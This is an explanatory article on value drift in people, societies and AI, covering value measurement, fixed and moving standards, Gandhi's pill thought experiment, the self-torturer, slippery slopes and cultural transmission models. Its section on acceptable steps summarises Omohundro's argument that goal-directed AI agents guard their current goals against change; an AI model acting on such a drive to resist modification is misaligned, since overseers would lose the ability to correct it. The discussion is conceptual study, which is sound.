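# Value drift under gradual change: how far people and societies can be modified while their values stay intact

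## What does it mean for values to stay the same?

Value drift is a change in the values of a person, an institution or a culture that the people who held those values did not choose and would not endorse. A value here is something people treat as worth pursuing for its own sake, such as honesty, comfort or the welfare of their children. Psychologists, sociologists and philosophers study such changes in people and societies, usually under other names, and writers on artificial intelligence (AI) apply the term to the goals of machines. Much of the interest is in gradual change, which happens through steps such as a dose of a drug, a legal reform, a new generation of citizens or a further round of training for an AI system. After any one step, the values may look much as they did before. Whether they are still intact after a hundred steps depends partly on the facts and partly on what "the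 same values" means, because values can stay the same in one sense of the phrase and change in another.

Value change is a broader term than value drift and covers any change in values, whether or not anyone endorses it. IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses the state of biodiversity, uses the term in its glossary for changes at every scale, from those within one person's lifetime to shifts between generations. A man who loses a prejudice after working beside the people he used to despise has changed his values, but this is not value drift if he is glad of the change on reflection.

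### Values, wants, beliefs and behaviour

The most widely used account of human values comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2023) describes values as beliefs about desirable goals. These beliefs carry strong feelings, apply across many situations, and serve as standards for judging actions, people and events. People rank their values by importance. Almost any action serves some values at the expense of others, so the trade-off among them guides the action. Schwartz sorts values into ten basic kinds, including power, hedonism, self-direction, benevolence, tradition and security.

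Some beliefs are values, such as the belief that independence is worth having. Others are about facts, such as the belief that a certain job would bring independence, and new evidence can overturn these without changing the value. TU Delft's *How to incorporate changing values in new technology?* describes how the continued use of wind turbines yielded new information about their effects on health, and health became a consideration in turbine design. TU Delft counts this among its five types of value change, but the case looks more like a change of factual belief, since people presumably cared about health all along and then learned that turbines could affect it.

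Unlike values, wants are temporary. A nurse at the end of a night shift wants to go home, but she values the care of her patients as much as she did the evening before. Money is harder to classify. Schwartz puts wealth under the value of power, but many people seek it only as a means to something else, and someone who stops saving once their pension is secure hasn't necessarily changed any of their values.

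The same behaviour can also rest on quite different values. In Schwartz's example, churchgoing may express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence, while sacrificing some pleasure and self-direction. A woman who attends every Sunday for forty years might go at first out of devotion and by the end for the company, so that her values change although her behaviour doesn't. The reverse happens when a donor stops giving to a charity because she has taken a large pay cut to work there, but still holds the value behind her donations as strongly as ever.

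Norms, which are shared rules for conduct in particular situations, can likewise differ from the values of the people who follow them. Nickel (2025), in *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change*, discusses a population that replaced the formal word for "you" with the informal one. A growing regard for equality probably accompanied the change, but speakers who still valued hierarchy also had to make it if they wanted to talk naturally. The gap is wider in what the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri calls pluralistic ignorance, in which every member of a group privately rejects a norm but follows it, believing that all the others approve. Her example is female genital cutting in countries such as Sudan and Djibouti, where surveys found low support for the practice even though it was widespread. *Understanding value change* (van de Poel, 2022) extends the idea of pluralistic ignorance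 from norms to values.

Survey answers can also change for reasons that have little to do with values. A well-known four-item measure by the political scientist Ronald Inglehart sorts people into materialists, who put economic and physical security first, and postmaterialists, who give priority to freedom and self-expression. Schwartz cites a test in which the number of materialists changed substantially when researchers replaced the item "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs". More people counted as materialists with the prices item when inflation was high, and with the jobs item when unemployment was high. A country could therefore seem to change its values on this measure because its economy had changed.

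### The same list, ranking, weights or verdicts

Suppose, as a simplification, that someone has three values, with weights adding up to 100 for how much each matters to her. She starts with 45 for helping others, 32 for independence and 23 for comfort. At each step, two points move from helping others to comfort.

| Step | Helping others | Independence | Comfort | Ranking | Largest shift since the start |
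|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 32 | 23 | helping, independence, comfort | 0 |
| 1 | 43 | 32 | 25 | helping, independence, comfort | 2 |
| 2 | 41 | 32 | 27 | helping, independence, comfort | 4 |
| 3 | 39 | 32 | 29 | helping, independence, comfort | 6 |
| 4 | 37 | 32 | 31 | helping, independence, comfort | 8 |
| 5 | 35 | 32 | 33 | helping, comfort, independence | 10 |
| 6 | 33 | 32 | 35 | comfort, helping, independence | 12 |
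| 7 | 31 | 32 | 37 | comfort, independence, helping | 14 |

Her list of values never changes. Her ranking of them stays the same for four steps, then reverses over the next three, though none of those three is bigger than the earlier steps. Independence drops to third place and then returns to second, while its weight stays at 32 throughout.

Her choices in particular cases may change before her ranking does. Suppose she must choose between relief work, which fully serves helping others but neither of her other values, and freelance work, which gives her full independence and half the comfort she could want. If she scores each job by adding up the weights of the values it serves, with comfort counted at half for freelance work, relief work wins at the start by 45 to 43.5. One step later, freelance work wins by 44.5 to 43, four steps before her ranking changes. But if one job serves all three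 values better than the other, no shift in the weights will change her choice.

Having the same list of values is the weakest kind of sameness. Nobody can lose it on Schwartz's theory, because, as van de Poel points out, the ten basic values are universal and only their relative importance can change. Requiring identical weights is so strict that hardly anyone would pass the test from one month to the next. Values can also change while their weights stay identical, because the labels may come to cover different things. Nickel revives a 1967 scheme by the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, which includes the gain, loss and re-weighting of values, as well as their extension to new objects and changes in the standard for achieving them. A person might give helping others 45 points all her life but start to count animals among the others, or decide that giving a tenth of her income is no longer enough.

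*Value Change and Technological Design* distinguishes value change from value conflict, in which a design cannot fully serve two values, such as safety and sustainability, at once. Such a conflict can last for decades without people changing how much weight they give either value.

### Fixed and moving standards

To decide whether the woman in the table has kept her values, we must also choose what to compare them with. We can compare her values at every later stage with those she had at the start (a fixed standard), or only with those she had at the stage before (a moving standard).

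If we tolerate a difference of up to five points in any weight, the judge passes the fixed standard at steps one and two but fails from step three onwards, when the gap reaches six points. She passes the moving standard every time, because no step shifts any weight by more than two points. For the same series of changes and the same tolerance, the choice of standard determines whether she has lost her values by step three or kept them throughout.

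If the judge compares rankings instead of weights, both standards show a change at step five. If her weights then settled at 31, 32 and 37 for the rest of her life, every later year would pass the moving standard but fail the fixed one.

Approval can follow the same pattern. The woman at the start might be dismayed to learn where she will end up, even though at each stage she would not have minded the next. That alone does not make the change a loss. Under a fixed standard, growing up counts as a loss along with corruption, since few adults hold the values they had at six. A moving standard with any tolerance allows every result that small enough steps can reach. Neither standard settles whether she would endorse the result if she knew the relevant facts and thought carefully.

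### Persons, groups and institutions

A group's values can change even if none of its members change theirs. Suppose seven of the ten members of a village society put tradition first. If three of those seven move away and are replaced by three people who care more about novelty, only four of the ten members now put tradition first, though nobody's priorities have changed. When this happens across a population through births and deaths, researchers call it cohort replacement.

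Newcomers may also bring new values without anyone giving up old ones. Nickel imagines a teenager in California in the 1990s who discovers the early internet and, with many others like him, comes to value open access and playful company online. His parents keep their old values, and he had no earlier values about life online. Nickel calls this emergent value change and contrasts it with the common picture in which most individuals in a society replace one set of values with another. The difference matters to anyone who wants to reverse or prevent a change, because persuading individuals to keep their values doesn't affect who joins the society.

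Institutions also have written rules. An institution's values, in the sense of what its rules and decisions treat as worth pursuing, can change separately from the values of its staff, and its decisions can change separately from its rules. The trustees of a hospital founded for the poor may vote to admit paying patients on equal terms while its doctors care about exactly what they did before. Or the charter may stay unchanged while managers give paying patients more and more of the beds.

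### Averages and places

Researchers who follow a group over time can measure mean-level change (a change in the group's average) and rank-order stability (the extent to which people keep their places relative to one another). The two are easy to confuse. Suppose Ada, Ben, Cem and Dora rate the importance of tradition at 2, 4, 6 and 8 out of ten, and ten years later at 3, 5, 7 and 9. The average has risen from 5 to 6, but rank-order stability is perfect because the four are still in the same order.

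Now let the later ratings be 4, 2, 8 and 6. The average is still 5, so there is no mean-level change, although every one of the four has moved by two points. Ada and Ben have swapped places, and so have Cem and Dora. The usual statistic here is Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from 1 for an identical order to −1 for a complete reversal:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / n(n² − 1)

where n is the number of people and d is the number of places each has moved. With four people who each move one place, Σd² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/60, or 0.6.

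Neither measure tracks the order of values inside one person. *Stick to your role!* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2024), a study that gave Schwartz's questionnaire to language models, illustrates the difference. Rank-order stability means that Jack always values tradition more than Jane does, while within-person stability means that he always values tradition more than benevolence.

The measures can diverge widely in the same data. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 people in the Netherlands from 2008 to 2020. The average importance of hedonism stayed about level, but the rank correlation between the first and last surveys was only 0.43, so people's answers shifted a good deal relative to one another. The correlation was already down to 0.50 after one year, which suggests that much of this shift was noise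 in the answers or passing moods rather than lasting change. The order of values within a person had an average correlation of 0.61 over the twelve years, with individuals ranging from a perfect match to an almost complete reversal.

### Keeping one's values and staying the same person

A woman who converts to a new religion at fifty may come to reject much of what she used to live for, but she is still the same person in the ordinary sense. She has the same body, memories and debts. Values can also outlast the person who held them, as when the founder of a school dies and her successor cares about the same things in the same order and to the same degree.

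Philosophers mostly explain what makes someone the same person over time by the continuity of their body and brain, or of their memory and other psychological connections. On psychological accounts, values are one of several such connections, so a change in values may weaken a person's continuity with their earlier self without ending it. Some people who identify closely with their values describe losing them as a small death. On most accounts of identity this is a figure of speech, but it conveys why they mind the loss.

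### Uses of the term "value drift"

Marisa, who interviewed eighteen effective altruists for an undergraduate thesis, traces the phrase "value drift" to discussions of AI safety in the rationalist community, a largely online group interested in reasoning and AI. Writers on AI use it for the possibility that a system's goals will shift as it learns or modifies itself, in ways its makers never intended. Effective altruists, members of a movement that looks for the most effective ways to help others, then adopted the phrase.

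The EA Forum's *Value drift* entry defines value drift as any change in the values of an individual or community, even a desirable one, but in practice the term mostly means that someone has become less committed to effective altruism. Marisa distinguishes "hierarchical" drift, in which a value moves up or down a person's ranking, from "transformative" drift, in which a person gains or loses a value. Twelve of her interviewees named competing commitments, such as family or personal comfort, as reasons they or others might withdraw, and she classes these as hierarchical. Meissner (2018), in *Concrete ways to reduce risks of value drift and lifestyle drift*, distinguishes both kinds from lifestyle drift, in which a person spends money or time on things like a larger house or a fancier wedding and has less left for altruism.

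Some members of the movement object to the term "value drift". They point out that nobody speaks of drift when a person becomes more altruistic. They also find it strange to describe what most people would call changing priorities with a term coined for deep, unintended changes in the goals of self-improving machines. The first objection seems right, but the second is only half right, since a lasting change in what someone ranks first is a change of values on Schwartz's account. Whether it is drift depends on whether they chose it or would endorse it. Marisa cites a drift rate of about 40 to 50 per cent over five years from earlier counts, but at least one of those counts sorted people by how much they gave and how far altruism shaped their decisions. Someone who gave less because they moved to a town with no fellow members could therefore be counted as a case of value drift while caring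 about the same things as before.

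## Can a series of acceptable steps end somewhere unacceptable?

In a thought experiment popular among writers on rationality and AI, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make murder seem acceptable to him without changing his other values. Gandhi refuses it. *Gandhi, murder pills, and mental illness* (erratio, 2010) explains that he decides by his current values. By those values, a future in which he kills people is terrible, however content he might be.

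The computer scientist Steve Omohundro applies the same reasoning to almost any agent that has goals. Such an agent picks the actions it expects to serve its current goals best, and it judges changes to those goals the same way. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the example of an agent that loves books until a malicious arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. The agent would then destroy what it used to protect, so it has good reason to guard its goals beforehand. Even a subtle change could do great harm, because the agent would act on it for the rest of its existence. According to Wikipedia's *Instrumental convergence*, Jürgen Schmidhuber reached a similar conclusion in 2009 about programs that rewrite themselves.

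There are exceptions, because an agent can sometimes serve its present goals better by changing them. Omohundro credits a colleague with the example of an agent that comes to value revenge for its own sake and lets its enemies know. Its enemies then have less reason to attack it, so whatever else it cares about is safer. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), from Omohundro's website, adds the example of criminal systems that agree to value obeying the law to stay out of prison.

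erratio also describes Charlie, who is very depressed and certain that life is meaningless. He turns down a permanent cure with no side effects because it would leave him believing that everything is fine, which he takes to be false. His reasoning has the same form as Gandhi's, though most people would probably want him to take the pill. One reader replied that Charlie might agree if he also cared about his family, whom his depression harms. Someone with several values can have reason to give up some of one for the sake of another, and this is what makes it possible to bargain with Gandhi.

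### A million dollars a pill

In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, Scott Alexander imagines offering Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1 per cent less reluctant to kill. Gandhi would refuse the money if the pill made him a murderer, but with 99 per cent of his reluctance he would still be a pacifist, and he could save lives by giving the million to charity, so he accepts. Then he gets the same offer again. He might plan to stop after five pills, if 95 per cent is the lowest level at which he can be sure of living by his ideals. But by the time he is offered the sixth, he cares a little less about pacifism than when he made the plan, and he wouldn't much mind going down to 90 per cent.

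The argument behind the story has five premises:

1. At each stage, a person judges the next change by the values he has at that stage.
2. He accepts any change below a certain size if he gets something worthwhile in return.
3. The size of change he will accept doesn't shrink much as his values move.
4. The offers keep coming, and they all push the same way.
5. Enough small changes in one direction add up to a change that he would have rejected at the start.

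If all of these hold, a series of changes can lead to values that the person would have refused at the start, even though he accepted each change when it came. The original Gandhi chose only the first five pills and would not endorse the ones his later selves chose, so for him the whole series counts as value drift.

Gandhi judges by his current values both when he refuses the murder pill and when he accepts the small ones. The tendency Omohundro describes, for agents to protect their present goals, doesn't prevent this drift, because after each pill Gandhi will protect whatever goals he has by then. Once his pacifism has fallen from 100 to 95, he has a reason to keep what remains, but not necessarily to recover the five points he has lost.

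### How much each stage will accept

Suppose Gandhi's reluctance starts at 100 points, and at every stage he would accept becoming a man up to 5 points less reluctant, but no more. A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between A and B and between B and C, it also holds between A and C. "Taller than" is transitive, but "would accept becoming" need not be. Gandhi at 100 would accept becoming the man at 95, who would accept becoming the man at 90, but Gandhi at 100 would not accept becoming the man at 90, because that is a drop of 10 points.

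A standard that shifts with each stage lets Gandhi go through all twenty stages of five pills each, which leaves him with a hundred million dollars and no reluctance. A fixed standard stops him after the first stage, at 95, with five million.

The argument fails if tolerance shrinks fast enough. Suppose that the pills also come in smaller doses, and that each stage tolerates half the shift that the last one did. The most he can lose is then

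5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … = 5 / (1 − ½) = 10

so he never falls below 90, however many pills he takes. He still ends up somewhere the original Gandhi would have refused, since by the second stage he is at 92.5, but he remains most of the pacifist he was.

His tolerance can also shrink at every stage without protecting him. Suppose he starts with 100 points of reluctance and at each stage tolerates losing 5 per cent of what remains. The tolerated loss falls from 5 points to 4.75 and then to about 4.5, but the losses eventually add up to nearly 100.

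| Stage | Always 5 points | 5% of what remains | Half the previous shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| 2 | 90 | 90.3 | 92.5 |
| 5 | 75 | 77.4 | 90.3 |
| 10 | 50 | 59.9 | just above 90 |
| 20 | 0 | 35.8 | just above 90 |

Gandhi's tolerance might also grow, since he may mind losing his pacifism less as he comes to care less about it. If it rose by one point at each stage, from 5 to 6 to 7 and so on, he would reach zero in eleven stages instead of twenty. He might instead become more cautious once he noticed that his behavior had changed. We can't work out by logic alone which of these happens in real people, but experiments on gradual wrongdoing offer some evidence.

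### Refusing the first pill, or setting a limit

Gandhi could avoid the problem by refusing the first pill. Alexander finds this odd, because Gandhi would be giving up a million dollars, and the lives it might save, to avoid becoming someone who would probably behave just as he does.

Whether Gandhi would be wise to take the first pill depends on what he expects his later selves to do. If each will look only one pill ahead, the first pill leads to all hundred, and by his present values he should refuse it. But suppose each will look ahead as carefully as he does, and will accept the money for another pill whenever the final result is within 5 points of his current level. A man with 5 points or fewer will go all the way to 0. A man at 6 will refuse the next pill because he knows that the man at 5 would go on to 0, which is too far. By the same reasoning, every multiple of 6 up to 96 is also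 a stopping point. The original Gandhi can therefore take four pills and stop at 96 without any oath, because the man at 96 knows that one more pill would lead him to 90. This only works if he can predict how his later selves will reason, and few people can predict themselves that well.

Alexander's solution is for Gandhi to set a limit in advance and bind himself to it. He calls this limit a Schelling fence, after the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people converge on an option because it stands out. Gandhi might swear to take only five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. The limit is somewhat arbitrary, since stopping at six pills would do almost as well, but if he abandons it, he has no better place to stop. Alexander compares this to playing a computer game late at night. Ten more minutes always seem harmless,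 so a player who means to stop at midnight does better to assume that the alternative is playing all night.

The fence holds only if the man at 95 still cares about whatever enforces it. An oath can restrain him if the pills have left his honesty intact, and the threat to his possessions can restrain him if he values them more than the five million dollars he could earn by going down to 90. The threat works only once, because afterward the friend has nothing left to destroy. The man at 95 would like to set his own limit at 90, and may see the old one as an obstacle left by someone else, as the older self of Derek Parfit's Russian nobleman might.

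A group can slide in a similar way without any of its members changing their values. Alexander imagines a country with fifty-one small religions, each with 1 per cent of the population. The other 49 per cent are atheists who hate religion. Followers of different religions dislike one another, so they go along with a ban on one religion, and then on two more. The remaining forty-eight have 48 per cent of the population, so the atheists outnumber them and can ban them too. A pact at the start to defend all fifty-one would have protected them. Each ban weakens the group's ability to resist the next, whereas Gandhi's pills weaken his willingness.

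### The self-torturer and the heap

*The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) presents a case that looks much like Gandhi's. A man agrees to wear a device that passes electric current through his body. Its dial runs from 0 to 1000, in steps so small that he can't feel the difference between adjacent settings. Once a week he may turn the dial up by one and receive $10,000, but he may never turn it down. Before each decision he can try different settings, so he knows what the high ones feel like. At every setting he prefers the next, which feels no worse and makes him richer. By the time he reaches 1000 he has $10 million, and he is in so much pain that he would gladly return it all to have the device turned off.

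The self-torturer's preferences are intransitive, because he prefers setting 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1000, but also prefers 0 to 1000. His values need not change, since he can care about money and freedom from pain as much on the last day as on the first. He then passes both the fixed and the moving standard and still ends up miserable. Gandhi's problem is different, because a later Gandhi with different preferences makes the later decisions. His preferences can be perfectly consistent at every stage. The original Gandhi, for example, prefers 95 points and five million dollars to 100 points and no money, and prefers either to 94 points and six million.

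Unlike Gandhi, who has no reluctance left by the end, the self-torturer wishes he had stopped earlier. Looking back can show a person that they have made the self-torturer's mistake, but it may not help someone whose values have changed. Many everyday cases could be of either kind. Quinn's examples, quoted in Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013), include one more bite of food and pleasant moments of idleness that add up to a wasted life. A man who has idled away thirty years may regret it bitterly, or he may have stopped wanting anything else.

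Philosophers disagree about what the self-torturer does wrong. Quinn thinks he should make a sensible plan at the start, such as stopping at 300, and keep to it unless he learns something new. Michael Bratman argues that he shouldn't abandon such a plan if he can foresee that he will regret doing so. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, objects that these answers fault only someone who made a plan, although a man who never made one and went to 1000 has also gone wrong. White would judge the self-torturer by the plans it would have been reasonable to adopt, whether or not he adopted any.

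Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman instead find the fault in the whole pattern of choices. A fairly painless life is a vague aim, and no single turn of the dial defeats it. The thousand turns can therefore be irrational together even if none is irrational alone. Andreou (2015), in *The real puzzle of the self-torturer*, finds it misleading to describe the case as a series of rational choices that leads to an option worse than the first. In her view, people also sort outcomes into categories such as good and terrible, and to be rational they must avoid a needlessly terrible one. That may mean stopping at a setting even though they would prefer the next.

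Some of these answers work less well for Gandhi. Bratman's relies on regret, which Gandhi won't feel. Tenenbaum and Raffman's needs an aim that lasts throughout, and the pills wear Gandhi's away. White's seems the most promising, since a reasonable Gandhi would have planned to stop after about five pills. But Gandhi at 60 can ask why he should follow a plan that suited someone with different values. The self-torturer can't raise that objection, because he still wants what he wanted at the start.

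Both cases resemble the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap. A million grains of sand make a heap, and taking one grain away from a heap always leaves a heap. Repeated often enough, this reasoning implies that a single grain is a heap, which is absurd. Philosophers disagree about where the reasoning goes wrong. Gandhi's argument also relies on small differences that seem not to matter, but its conclusion isn't absurd, since a pacifist could gradually become a murderer. Unlike Gandhi's case, the sorites involves no choices, and what counts as a heap stays the same throughout.

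Gandhi's case doesn't depend on a vague word either. Nobody can say at exactly how many points he stops being a pacifist, but the calculation from 100 to 0 never uses the word "pacifist". The self-torturer is closer to the sorites, because "feels no worse than" holds between neighbouring settings but fails between distant ones. There may be no last safe setting. The Brains Blog's *Rational powers in action III instrumental rationality and indeterminate ends* makes a similar argument about someone who listens to the radio while baking, saying there need not be a last moment to stop listening before the baking suffers.

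### Drifting into a big decision

Gandhi knows what each pill will do to him. People often change their lives without facing any such choice, by making one small decision after another and only later seeing that together these amounted to a big one. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit calls this drifting in *Big Decisions* (2006). She contrasts it with opting, in which someone knowingly makes a choice that will transform them, and with converting, as when a person takes up or abandons a religion or communism.

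A law graduate who hopes to represent poor clients might take a corporate job for a year to pay off her loans. She then buys a flat she can afford only on a corporate salary, and later turns down a post at a legal aid office because her daughter has just started school nearby. At forty she is a corporate lawyer who enjoys winning for large companies. She thought carefully about each decision, but never about whether to care less about the poor. Gandhi could set a limit because he knew which value was at stake and how much each pill would take away, whereas she would first have had to notice that her values were at stake.

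Ullmann-Margalit also tells of a man who hesitated to have children because he didn't want to become as boring as his friends had after they had theirs. He eventually had a child, became just as boring, and was happy. She asks how anyone could judge whether he decided rightly, since he disapproved of the change beforehand and approved of it afterward. Others experience parenthood mainly as a gain. Cardiff University's *Choosing for changing selves I* describes people who had been fairly indifferent to raising a child and came to value theirs above almost everything else. Ullmann-Margalit raised such problems before the philosopher L. A. Paul made them widely known as "transformative choices" (Oxford University Press, 2021).

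Small steps can also be a sensible way to approach a big decision, a strategy Ullmann-Margalit wrote about with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. A couple who live together before they marry may learn things they could not have learned by thinking about it. They can easily turn back if they find they don't suit each other. They are less likely to do so if living together also changes what they want, even though nothing prevents them from leaving. In Quinn's case the rules forbid retreat, whereas Gandhi might refuse even a free antidote because his values have changed.

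### Slippery slopes and the status quo

LaFollette (*Living on a Slippery Slope*, 2005) would be wary of using Gandhi's story as a reason to resist change. LaFollette defines a slippery-slope argument as one in which people judge an action that seems permissible in itself to be probably immoral, because it will probably lead, through small and similar steps, to something immoral. LaFollette accepts that some such arguments are sound, but thinks people mainly use them to defend the status quo.

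In a debate on slavery published in 1846, a preacher warned that freeing black people might lead to black governors, legislators and judges. In 1792 Thomas Taylor mocked Mary Wollstonecraft's defence of women's rights by arguing that the same steps would lead to rights for animals. LaFollette grants that small changes sometimes do lead to large ones, as these opponents feared, but argues that they were wrong to assume the large changes would be bad. He adds that many people could not have seen what was wrong with racism and sexism until they had taken some small steps away from them.

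A serious objection to a fixed standard is that it can also preserve bad values. Suppose the person taking the pills is not Gandhi but a slave-owner in 1840, and each pill removes 1 per cent of his belief in white supremacy. A fence at 95 per cent would preserve nearly all of that belief, and he might be as horrified by his great-grandchildren's views as Gandhi would be by the murderer's. The argument from small steps can show that the person at the start would have refused the result, but not that the result is worse.

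LaFollette also wants evidence that the later steps will follow. A counsellor who tells a recovering alcoholic not to have a single drink has a strong case if one drink has led to a relapse before. It would be silly to warn devoted parents that one dinner out will lead them to spend their children's college money on a cruise. Sometimes the later steps don't follow. Alexander's opening example of a feared first step is a ban on Holocaust denial, and he notes that parts of Europe have had such bans for years without much trouble.

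Even when the later steps follow, the harm can arise in different ways. LaFollette distinguishes slippery slopes from cumulative effects, as when one person does no harm by walking on the grass but ten thousand people ruin it. The self-torturer's pain accumulates like the damage to the grass, since turning the dial once gives him no new reason to turn it again. Gandhi's losses accumulate too, but each pill also makes him more willing to take the next.

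In law and politics, different people often take the later steps. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh, 2003) covers cases in which someone accepts one policy but fears that it will lead other legislators, voters or judges to adopt a worse one. Opponents of physician-assisted suicide similarly fear that successive doctors will each make a slightly wider exception to the rule against taking patients' lives. This could happen without any doctor's values changing much, provided that each started from the practice of the previous ones. Even if one doctor committed herself to a limit, her successors could still go beyond it.

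LaFollette thinks refusing the first step isn't always safe either, because people also form habits through what they fail to do. Someone who ignores a friend's troubles today will find it slightly easier to ignore them next time. So Gandhi could refuse every pill and still care less about other people ten years later.

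## How do small changes add up over many steps?

The argument about Gandhi depends on the pills all pushing the same way. If steps go in opposite directions, much of the change cancels out, and if something pulls a value back towards where it started, the total change may stop growing. So the size of each step doesn't reliably predict where a long series will end.

### Directed, random and self-correcting steps

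Suppose someone's regard for a value starts at 0 on some scale and moves by 0.1 at each step. If every step goes the same way, the distance from the start after n steps of size s is

D = s × n

or 10 after 100 steps. If a coin toss decides the direction each time, the typical distance is only

D = s × √n

or 1 after 100 steps. "Typical" here means the root mean square: square the distance in each of many such series, average the squares and take the square root. With independent steps the squares simply add up, so 100 steps with a square of 0.01 each make a total of 1.

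Now suppose that something also pulls the value back towards a set point. A man who notices that he has been neglecting his friends may make it up to them, for example. If a share k of each deviation carries over to the next step, and a new random step of 0.1 comes on top, the typical distance levels off at

D = s / √(1 − k²)

With k at 0.9, this is 0.1/√0.19, or about 0.23. At that distance, the pull removes as much as the new steps add.

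| Steps | All in one direction | Random | Random, with 90% carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 0.23 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 3.2 | 0.23 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.23 |

Real series can mix these patterns. Suppose a value moves in random steps of 0.1 but also drifts by 0.01 per step in one direction. Nobody would notice the drift in a single step, but after 100 steps it has moved the value by 1, as far as the randomness typically has. After 10,000 steps the drift has moved the value by 100, and the randomness by only about 10. A pull towards a set point can limit even a steady push. If every step adds 0.1 in the same direction but only 90 per cent of the total carries over, the value settles at 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1.

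The formula for random steps requires each step to be independent of the ones before. If a step in one direction makes another in that direction more likely, as with Gandhi's pills, the value drifts further than the formula predicts. The self-correcting pattern needs a fixed set point, such as the diary a woman kept at twenty and still checks herself against. If she compares herself only with her friends, and they are all changing together, nothing pulls her back to where she began.

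Random steps are also easy to miss in a large group. If 10,000 people each take 100 independent random steps, the typical person moves by 1, but the group's average moves by only about 0.01, so a survey that reported only averages would show almost no change.

### Copying from one generation to the next

Values also change when parents pass them on to children, or when a group's old members pass them on to new ones. If each such copy preserves a given rule with probability f, the chance that the rule survives n copies is fⁿ. When f is 99 per cent, about 37 per cent of rules survive 100 copies, and half are lost after 69. When f is 99.9 per cent, about 90 per cent survive 100 copies, and half are lost after 693. At 25 years to a generation, 100 copies from parent to child take 2,500 years.

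This calculation assumes that copying errors are independent and that no later error undoes an earlier one. If a rule has only two versions, such as eating pork or abstaining, a second mistake restores the original. About 57 per cent of lines of descent would then match the original after 100 copies at 99 per cent fidelity, only slightly more than the 50 per cent expected by chance.

Learners can reduce errors by copying from more than one person. McElreath and Henrich (2006), in *Modeling Cultural Evolution*, describe a model by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson in which each learner observes two people and adopts the average of what she sees. Let V be the variance of a value among the adults (the average squared distance from their mean) and e the variance of the mistakes that learners make in observing it. The variance among the learners is then

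V′ = ½(V + e)

Averaging alone would halve the variance in each generation until everyone was alike. Mistakes add variation back, so the variance settles at e, where the two effects balance. If a typical mistake is 0.1, people end up differing from the mean by about 0.1. If each person copies only one model, there is no averaging, so the mistakes accumulate like random steps and reach a typical size of 1 after 100 generations. With five models, the variance settles at e/4, which gives a typical difference of 0.05.

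Averaging keeps people's values close to one another, but the group's mean can still drift. In a group of 10,000 who choose at random whom to learn from, the mean moves by only about 0.01 in 100 generations. In a group of ten it moves by about 0.3, so a small sect could move well away from its founders' values while its members still agreed with one another.

When people either hold a value or don't, learners can copy the majority. Suppose a learner observes three people who all hold the same value and has a 1 per cent chance of misreading each. She learns the wrong value only if she misreads at least two of them, which happens about three times in 10,000. If every generation learns this way, the share of people with the wrong value stays near that level instead of building up. McElreath and Henrich cite a model by Henrich and Boyd in which learners who favour common variants greatly reduce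 their errors in the same way. But copying the majority preserves whatever value most people hold, good or bad, and it can't correct a mistake that most learners make.

### Selection when copying is exact

A group's average values can change even if every copy is perfect, because some people have more imitators than others. The Price equation, named after George Price, who worked on evolutionary theory, separates this effect from the changes that happen in copying:

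Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

Here z is the weight a person gives to some value, w is the number of learners who copy that person (the model), and Δz is the difference between a learner's weight and the model's. A bar marks an average, E is the average over all models, and Cov is the covariance, which measures how far two things rise and fall together. The change in the average weight has two parts. The first is the tendency of people who give the value more weight to have more imitators. The second is the average change in weight during copying, with models who have more learners counting for more.

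Suppose half of a group give tradition 40 points and the other half give it 60, so the average is 50. Every hundred people in the first half have 90 learners, and every hundred in the second half have 110. If the learners copy exactly, the second term is zero and the first is 1, so the average rises to 51 although nobody has changed their mind. If this continues for ten generations, 88 per cent of the group will give tradition 60 points, and the average will be 57.6. It can never pass 60, because selection only changes how common existing values are. Copying errors can supply new values, which is one reason McElreath and Henrich reject the idea that noisy learning prevents a culture from evolving.

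If learners in the first generation also end up giving tradition one point less than their models do, the second term is −1 and the average stays at 50. A stable average may therefore result from two processes that cancel out, in which case it would start to move if either one stopped.

The Price equation holds for any group in which we can match learners to the people they learned from. It accounts for a change that has already happened, but we can't use it to forecast beyond the next generation unless we know how the covariance will change.

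### A tradition in the laboratory

A fixed point of light in a dark room seems to move. In 1961 R. C. Jacobs and Donald Campbell used this illusion to create a small tradition and see how long it would last. In one condition, three of the experimenters' helpers sat with one real participant and said the light moved 15 or 16 inches. People in groups without helpers estimated about 4 inches. After each round a new participant replaced one of the helpers, so by the fourth generation the group consisted entirely of real participants who had learned from the others.

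The exaggeration lasted for several replacements after the last helper had left, but it faded. Estimates fell sharply towards the natural level in every condition, and starting with more helpers made little clear difference. According to MacNeil and Sherif's *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness*, Jacobs and Campbell attributed the decline partly to newcomers who each judged a little lower than the people they had learned from. On this account, many small departures added up because they all went in the same direction.

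MacNeil and Sherif suspected that the tradition had collapsed because it was so implausible. People judging alone rarely give estimates that high or keep them all within an inch. They ran a version with high-school boys in groups of four. Helpers gave estimates around 12 inches in one set of groups and around 18 inches in another, in both cases spread over a more believable 7-inch range. A third set of groups had no helpers.

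| Generation without helpers | Began at 12 inches | Began at 18 inches | Never had helpers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.2 | 15.9 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 10.6 | 13.1 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 8.2 | 4.1 |
| 6 | 8.2 | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 4.6 |

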